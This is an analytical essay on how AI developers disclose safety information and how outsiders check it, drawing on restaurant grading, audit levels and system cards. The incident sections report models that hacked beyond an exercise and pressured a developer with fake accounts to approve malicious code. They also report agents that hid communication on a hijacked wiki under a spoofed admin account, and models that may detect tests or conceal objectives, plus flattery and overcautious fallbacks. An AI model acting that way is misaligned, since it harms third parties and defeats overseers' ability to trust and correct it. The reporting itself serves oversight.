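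Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2026, only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of new models. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use. The advice is fair, but it went to the one company that had provided the evidence for it. Other companies may do the same or worse, but reviewers can't criticise them for practices they haven't disclosed.

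Overall, though, the reviewers did not reward silence. OpenAI led the nine companies on risk assessment, partly because of its outside testing, and Alibaba got credit for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. The reviewers were less consistent about whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some thought there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against staff. If experts comparing companies can find a lack of reports mildly reassuring, a clinic manager with an afternoon to choose a product probably will too.

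The penalty for disclosure is likely to be strongest for individual embarrassing facts and among hurried readers. It may also discourage developers from testing in the first place. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to publish all results leads sellers to collect fewer of them; a drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. A developer that expects criticism for each failure it reports has a similar incentive to test less, even without a legal duty to publish. Publishing good results can also create a problem, because a company that publishes a strong score this year will face awkward questions if it leaves out a weaker one next year. If a product may have contributed to a death, a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

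### Restaurants and hospitals

Other industries have used disclosure for long enough that its effects can be seen. In a well-known case from November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results.

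Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders.

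Some cities in the county adopted the ordinance late, and until they did, their restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene improved there almost as much as where display was compulsory. This seems to support Grossman and Milgrom, provided that somebody supplies a standard, trustworthy grade. But Jin and Leslie warn that the restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory soon.

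Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and people cited the finding on illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to the period 1983–2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, so illness was already falling from a peak in both Los Angeles and neighbouring counties. The original method produced nearly the same "effect" of grading when they applied it to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading.

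Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles is pronounced only compared with central and northern California, and is statistically insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. The latter seems the better comparison because the outbreak was in that region, so the claim that grades prevented a fifth of these hospital admissions is now doubtful.

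Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue. The revenue result still suggests that customers respond to a simple grade on the door. The scores are now harder to interpret, because inspectors may have marked more generously once a bad grade could hurt a business, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to argue that hygiene really had improved. Similarly, once customers choose AI models by a published safety score, the score can rise without the models becoming any safer.

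Voluntary grades have a less consistent record. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced them in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is that some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to set themselves apart from places that were eager to advertise. A famous AI developer might likewise feel no need to prove itself, so a customer who always reads silence as bad news will sometimes be wrong.

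Report cards for hospitals and doctors, which New York and Pennsylvania adopted in the early 1990s, had a worse side effect. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite concluded in 2003 that report cards on heart surgery had left society worse off because they gave providers an incentive to avoid the sickest patients. Suppose, for example, that a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and ten very sick ones, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick patients, the rate falls to 1%, although the surgery is no better and the people who most needed it have to go elsewhere. Statisticians can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon often knows things about a patient that the adjustment misses.

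A developer could improve its published health scores in much the same way, by training the model to refuse difficult questions or by choosing a test with few of them. The triage assistant would then be least helpful when the nurse most needed help. This risk is more a reason to measure carefully and publish refusals alongside errors than a reason for secrecy.

Elsewhere, disclosure has often had small effects. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only slightly, and that school grades affected local house prices at first, but less over time.

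### Promises that depend on rivals

In theory, competition encourages disclosure because developers with good safety practices want to stand out from those with bad ones. It can also make developers less willing to commit to restrictions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

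Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers thought Meta had backed away from its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both support a pause in principle, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Neither has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

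There is a reasonable case for such conditions. If the most careful developer stops alone, its customers may move to a less careful one, and the world may be no safer. A promise that a company will break under pressure is also worth less than a weaker one it will keep. But a conditional promise is much harder for outsiders to use, because customers can't tell which safeguards to expect without also knowing what rivals are doing and whether the developer thinks this releases it from the promise. One company's secrecy can also weaken the commitments of others. If a developer will relax a safeguard when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without it, and that competitor publishes nothing about its safeguards, the developer has to guess whether the condition has been met, and it has a commercial reason to guess that it has.

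The institute's reviewers drew a harsher conclusion, and one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the reviewers' grades and wording. It gives less reason to doubt the changes themselves, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

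### Customers, reputation and rankings

Some developers disclose a great deal even though no law requires it, probably partly because of their customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs depend mainly on business customers, who can ask for documents before signing a contract and refuse to buy without them. These three companies are also less famous for their models than OpenAI or Google. Dranove and Jin note that good reviews are especially valuable to companies without a strong brand, and mention the common belief that *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. A smaller AI developer may be using openness for the same purpose.

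Mistral, which also has many business customers, sees its role differently. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and can build in the controls they need. This argument has some merit, since a hospital may well know better than Mistral which controls it needs. But a customer who takes on the work of making a model safe needs to know more about the model's weaknesses, so the argument is a better case for fewer built-in restrictions than for less disclosure.

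Rankings have had some measurable influence on disclosure. Between the first transparency index in October 2023 and the second in May 2024, the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, which accounted for much of the rise. For Writer, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha, new disclosures supplied about half of their points. Some of the disclosures were minor, such as clarifications by several companies that they had not used human labour to create training data. But some companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and some set up internal procedures to prepare their reports.

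The ranking's influence does not seem to last for every company. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked near the middle of the full 2025 list. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can embarrass the worst performers without giving the others much reason to disclose more than is normal.

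Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that most of them now respond, though they showed little interest at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own institute's influence, and xAI, which had responded before, did not respond in 2026. Five of the nine companies have published and recently updated safety frameworks, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from customers and rankings and how much from the law.

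## How outsiders can check what a developer says

A developer can give customers the wrong impression without writing anything false, so anyone who checks its safety claims has to look for missing facts as well as false statements.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a developer's model and a rival's are equally good at medicine, and the developer compares them on ten tests. Its model will come out ahead on about five by luck. If the developer publishes only those five, every number will be correct, but readers will conclude that its model is better.

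The choice of tests can mislead even when nobody is trying to make the model look good. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three dangers: models that act against human intentions, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A clinic manager could read the whole report without learning how the model handles questions about chest pain.

The number of test runs matters too, because some bad behaviour is intermittent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government-funded body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the model was equally likely to do this in every run, a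 tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed 13 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

How thoroughly a developer searches its records can affect how many incidents it reports, as Anthropic's searches show. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and that these transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.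 The July disclosure accurately reported what Anthropic had found but undercounted the incidents, and the company learned this because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

A developer may also report a correct score that comes from a different version of the model, as IBM did when it reported Granite 3.0 scores for Granite 3.3. Those scores could not show whether the newer model was safer, though it may well have been.

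Developers can also leave out things they know. In one case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They also created an account that looked like an administrator's, with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

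Some errors are harder for outsiders to catch because they occur in the developer's own operations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters had been off for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded its February verdict. An outsider testing the public product in February would probably not have noticed the problem, because that product's filters were on.

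### Testing the model again

The simplest check is to repeat a test the developer has published. The software firm that built the triage assistant could do this, paying for staff time and use of the model. It would learn whether the published score holds for the version it plans to sell. But it would need the developer's code and prompts, and in the 2025 index only IBM had released these for its risk tests. The firm would also learn nothing about the tests the developer chose not to publish.

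The firm could also write its own tests, though it would need many cases. Suppose it gives the assistant 100 descriptions of heart attacks and the assistant recognises all of them. An assistant that misses 3% of heart attacks would still recognise all 100 about one time in 20. To be similarly confident that the assistant misses fewer than one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

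Outside evaluators a developer invites in can see more. Some test models before release, and some get versions with certain safeguards switched off, as AISI did with Mythos 5. British taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't depend on the developer for its income. Other arrangements are harder to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If testing finishes only after a developer's staff have used a model widely, as happened at OpenAI, it may miss the period when the risk was greatest.

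Outside testing can also leave the cause of a result unclear. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain it, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results give customers no assurance about ordinary use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

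Testing can also harm third parties. The software developer whom Mythos 5 pressed had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice for these tests, but it has since stopped doing so.

### Reviewing a confidential report

A reviewer can also examine the developer's own argument that its models are safe, including the parts the public cannot read. METR has done most of the well-known reviews of this kind. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff saw the unredacted report, received written answers to questions and interviewed Anthropic employees. They had to take many of the answers on trust, which would have been a serious weakness if Anthropic had been trying to deceive them.

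Donations pay for most of METR's work, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it significant free access to their models. This access is a much weaker tie than a fee, but a developer could make METR's research harder by withdrawing it.

Outside review can improve a developer's report. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

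In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic had argued that misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm because its models probably could not do much serious harm unnoticed, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger.

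*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because capabilities are the factor most likely to change. Anthropic warns in the report that they could grow suddenly as models get larger.

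They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is serious because an assessment that often misses high risk adds very little information, even when its verdict is right. Suppose a reader thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and an assessment returns a verdict of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A verdict of "low" should then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of low risk only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

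After reviewing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on the public evidence would therefore have been too optimistic, and could not have corrected the mistake by reading more closely.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Even an unused veto is a problem, though, because readers see only the reviews that a developer allows. If developers blocked the harshest reviews, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is.

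METR's access then improved, but it could not publish everything it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw extensive confidential data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

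METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because the November team could show the public only a small part of its best evidence. It saw far more than the October reviewers, who could publish everything they wrote.

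A review of one company's report also cannot show whether its rivals are any better. In early 2026, METR tried a joint approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It covered misalignment in agents the companies use internally, so it would be little help to a clinic choosing between their products.

### Auditing the whole company

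Brundage and colleagues propose a broader check called frontier AI auditing. Independent experts with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the model's internals, training records, the company's allocation of computing power and the minutes of its decisions, and would interview staff. The audit would cover ordinary errors, such as false medical information, as well as catastrophes. It would also cover how the company is run, because a well-tested model can still be dangerous if thieves can steal it or an executive can ignore the test results.

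In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

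The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the clinic.

| Level | What the auditors do | What the clinic could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Look mainly at a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | Competent outsiders found the claims about this system credible, provided that the company was honest with them |
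| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company | The company's practices probably match its claims, though a determined deception could succeed |
| AAL-3 | Take even fewer things for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | Serious gaps or false claims are unlikely |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | The company did not mislead the auditors about anything important |

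Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone was achieving in January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

Even an AAL-4 audit would not show that a model is good at triage, though it might confirm with great certainty that the developer had never tested this. According to the paper, an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes, so each finding should state its conditions and lapse when they no longer hold. The clinic would need to check the date, version and scope before relying on the auditor's conclusion.

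Since January, Anthropic has announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. These arrangements look like a step towards AAL-2, but they are one developer's voluntary choice, and Illinois will not require annual audits of large developers until 2028.

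### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees may know things that every other check would miss, such as a bad result that a manager decided not to publish. But those who speak up may lose their jobs, their standing in the industry and, if the company is about to sell shares, a lot of money. Most employees also see only their own part of the company. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

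Public resignations are often too general to test a developer's claims. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon left the company in September and, according to The State of AI, insisted that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt". These departures show that well-informed people were worried enough to leave, but a clinic could not use either statement to check a particular result in a system card. For that, it would need a specific allegation, ideally with documents, that a regulator or auditor could investigate.

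### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules about what they disclose. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing for a share offering misstates an important fact, or omits one that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company whose filing reported the five tests its product won but left out the five it lost could be liable even if every number was right.

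Developers are not generally liable to customers for false statements in a system card in the way they are to investors for false statements in a prospectus, although California bans some false statements about catastrophic risk and ordinary fraud law still applies. Independent accountants must audit the financial statements in a prospectus, but nobody has to audit a system card or a prospectus's statements about AI safety.

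Anthropic has written both kinds of document. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, and that 93 of the 335 pages are about risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

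Some of these warnings affect how far customers can trust a system card. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

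Anthropic has also disclosed such worries to people other than investors. It raised its public risk estimate in its September system card, and its August report has a section on the limits of its assessment. The system card is also more useful for choosing a product, because a clinic would learn more from its health benchmarks than from a warning about risks to humanity. But investors have a stronger legal remedy if what they read is misleading.

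The length of the risk section is also a poor measure of candour. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if it occurs, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything they can think of. The warnings also describe harm from the investor's point of view, so an injury to a patient would matter as a possible lawsuit or bad publicity. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents and "could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay quotes it.

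Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. In the meantime, securities law could make system cards somewhat more reliable. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, investors may be able to sue over misleading statements outside the prospectus, possibly including those in a system card, if the statements affected the share price. Any damages would go to the shareholders, so the clinic and its patients would have to rely on other laws.

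## What deployers need to know before and after a model goes into use

The software firm and the clinic have four decisions to make about the triage assistant: which model to buy, which safeguards to add, what to test again after a change, and when to stop using it. The table shows what they need to know for each decision and which document should tell them. (The EU also has a standard form for some of this information.)

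| Decision | What the firm and the clinic need to know | Where they should find it | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to buy | How well it does this task, for which patients, and what happens to their data | System card; customer documentation | They inherit a weakness the developer already knew about |
| Which safeguards to add | What the developer already blocks, and how often each filter misses harm or stops harmless requests | System card for the model or the filter | Needless restrictions, or more warnings than the staff can read |
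| What to test again | What changed, when, and for which requests | Change log | They repeat every test, or trust results that no longer apply |
| When to stop | Known failures, retirement dates and suspensions, plus the clinic's own record of mistakes | Incident reports; change log | False confidence, or no replacement ready |

### Which model to buy

An overall score isn't enough for this decision. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the heart attacks in a developer's test, and 90% of those heart attacks are in men. It could be recognising 97% of the men's heart attacks and only 77% of the women's. If half of the clinic's heart attacks were in women, the assistant would catch only 87%. Raman and colleagues cite real gaps like this. Systems that detect melanoma are more accurate on lighter skin, and speech recognition is consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English.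 The speech recognition gap would matter if the firm later let patients talk to the assistant directly.

The clinic also needs to know what happens to its patients' data. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that it would keep all requests and answers for 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud. It wanted the data to detect new attacks, including ones spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that the rule overrides existing agreements not to retain a customer's data, and that customers cannot opt out.

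Forrester, which sells advice to business buyers, also warns that a supplier can switch to a new model overnight. The software firm could start sending patients' symptoms to Fable 5 before the clinic had assessed the model. Anthropic told its own customers about the new rule, but the clinic is the software firm's customer and would have to hear about the change from the firm.

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies like the software firm handle safety when they build on other people's models. It is another version of the study of downstream developers mentioned earlier, with 18 interviews instead of 16. Alongside the survey of 86 practitioners, it includes an analysis of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

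The sample is small and probably not very typical. The researchers interviewed five of their own contacts and 13 of the 667 people they approached through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For the survey, they recruited 128 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded 42 who lacked experience or described their projects inadequately. Nearly half of the remaining 86 had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. The study dates from early 2025, and practices may have improved since.

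Fourteen of the 18 interviewees said they tested models for safety, but only five described reading about a model's robustness or ethical problems, and only three described examining the data behind it. Eight relied on model suppliers to follow good safety practices, often because the suppliers had good reputations. Some of the testing was limited. For example, one interviewee picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe.

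Of the 11 possible obstacles in the survey, respondents agreed most strongly that they had too few people and that documentation was poor, both of which scored 4.26 out of 5. The ranking doesn't mean much, because even the lowest obstacle scored 3.72, and people taking surveys tend to agree that most of the problems listed are real. The interviews are more informative about what is wrong with the documentation. One developer said that public benchmarks often didn't match the tasks that mattered for the project. The triage firm would find the same if it looked for a test of how well models judge urgency.

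Downstream developers seem to worry too little about how people use their products. Gao and colleagues linked about half of 874 incidents to unreliable models, and 31% to people who used a system for something it wasn't meant for or relied on it too much. Survey respondents rated this kind of misuse as the least important of eight concerns, though they still gave it 4.21 out of 5. One interviewee described people using software for medical purposes although it had no medical certification. A clear statement of what a developer tested, and on whom, would help a clinic avoid a similar mistake.

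Only four of the incidents involved the data that developers used to train the original model. The database mostly records what users can see, so the low count doesn't show that training data is harmless. A patient may notice that an assistant gave bad advice but can't trace the advice to a gap in the training data.

### Which safeguards to add

If the firm wants to add a filter that alerts a nurse when a caller may be suicidal, it needs to know how many such calls the filter misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Developers have often kept these numbers private, even for products whose failures are very serious.

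In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms can catch known images by comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified, but they need a classifier to catch images that nobody has catalogued. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that platforms had relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about how well they worked.

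An invented example shows the effect of the error rates. A platform receives 10 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal, and its classifier detects 90% of those. If it also flags 0.1% of the legal images, about 8% of the images it flags are illegal. If it flags 0.01% of the legal images, the share rises to about 47%. The table adds a hotline that receives 10,000 images, half of them illegal, and assumes that a person needs one minute to review each flagged image.

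| Who uses the classifier | False-alarm rate | Illegal images found | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% | 182 hours |
| Platform | 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 32 hours |
| Hotline | 0.1% | 4,500 | 5 | 99.9% | 75 hours |

A platform that doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't tell whether it needs one reviewer or five. It might also report innocent people to the police if it assumed that most flags were right. Even if the platform and the hotline used the same classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of correct flags would be 8% for the platform and 99.9% for the hotline. So if a developer tests its classifier on a collection in which half the images are illegal, and publishes only the share of flags that were right, the figure will be accurate but badly misleading for a platform. The developer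 has to publish the error rates, and each deployer has to combine them with an estimate of how common illegal images are in its own traffic.

The acceptable rate also depends on scale. A false-alarm rate of 2% would give the platform about 200,000 false alarms, far more than it could review. At the same rate, the suicide filter at a clinic with 500 calls a week would raise about ten, which a nurse could easily check. The clinic might reasonably choose a more sensitive setting that misses fewer callers but raises more false alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI's card gives substantial detail on this trade-off.

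OpenAI also broke down the results by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal detected about 61% of illegal images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. The gap on a real platform may be larger or smaller, because its images will differ from those in the test. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look.

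With this disclosure, a platform could make the classifier more sensitive and hire more people to handle the extra false alarms, run a second classifier alongside it, or put more effort into responding to users' reports. If the platform had only an average detection rate, it would have no reason to do these things and would wrongly believe that it was protecting all children about equally.

The platform would have trouble choosing the second classifier, however. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, recommends classifiers from Thorn and Google. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, other developers don't publish model cards for classifiers of this kind, so a platform can't tell whether those classifiers have the same gap. A hurried buyer might reject OpenAI's classifier because of the 61% and choose one that does even worse. A poor choice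 would still be the platform's responsibility, because OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers who build on its services responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content according to a written policy. OpenAI said in the technical report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that the model can be slow and need a lot of computing power. The report also shows that the small version of the model tied with the large one on one public test and beat it slightly on another (79.9% against 79.3%), so the triage firm would have good reason to try the cheaper version first.

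Those percentages are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a filter finds with the share of its flags that are right. A filter could score 80% by achieving 80% on both measures, or 93% on one and 70% on the other. The firm would therefore have to measure the two rates itself to estimate how many alerts the nurses would get.

The firm also needs to know what the developer already blocks. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious and told customers that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. A firm that didn't know this might add its own cautious medical filter. If each filter wrongly stopped 4% of harmless requests, and they stopped different ones, nurses would lose the assistant's help on 8% of their harmless requests. The firm could also err in the other direction by assuming that the developer's filters cover everything. Forrester notes that Anthropic,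 not the customer, decides what those filters look for and how sensitive they are, and recommends that companies add their own controls for anything else they want to prevent.

### What to test again

A test result applies to the system the firm tested, and developers can change that system without telling anyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, explained the withdrawal on April 29, and gave a longer account on May 2. It hadn't announced the update beforehand because it had expected the effects to be subtle, and its tests before release hadn't specifically measured flattery.

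A triage assistant with the same fault could be dangerous. If a nurse typed that a patient's chest pain was probably heartburn, the assistant might agree. The firm might also miss the fault if its test cases listed symptoms but never a nurse's opinion.

Sometimes the software around a model changes while the model stays the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic faced a wave of complaints after quietly changing Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said made it worse.

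A firm can avoid some of these surprises by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of the newest. This gives the firm time to test the next version before switching. But developers eventually retire old versions, and the filters around a pinned model, such as the biology filters that Anthropic loosened in August 2026, may still change.

Those filters matter to the triage firm because they can change which model answers its requests. At launch, Anthropic said that requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It called this a fallback and promised to tell users each time. It also said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

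That average was almost useless to the triage firm. Anthropic said in the same announcement that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back. If medical questions made up 3% of all sessions and all of them fell back, the overall rate could still be under 5%. The firm would then be paying for Fable 5 while much of its traffic went to Opus 4.8. It needed the fallback rate for medical questions, which it could have estimated by sending a few hundred typical ones and counting how many fell back.

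The promised notices would help the firm more than the clinic, because they would reach the firm's software first and a nurse would see one only if the firm chose to display it. The notices may not have been clear enough for testers, either. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench. It also reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

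Anthropic announced the August change on the day it made the change. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company said users would see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. The triage firm therefore knew to retest those questions. Fable 5 might now answer questions that had gone to Opus 4.8 in July, and although it is generally the stronger model, it might handle some symptoms differently.

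Anthropic was much less open about another restriction at launch. Fable 5 also limited its help with some requests about developing advanced AI and did not tell the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the model's 319-page system card. AI researchers found the passage and protested, and on June 10, the day after the launch, the company agreed to make the restriction visible.

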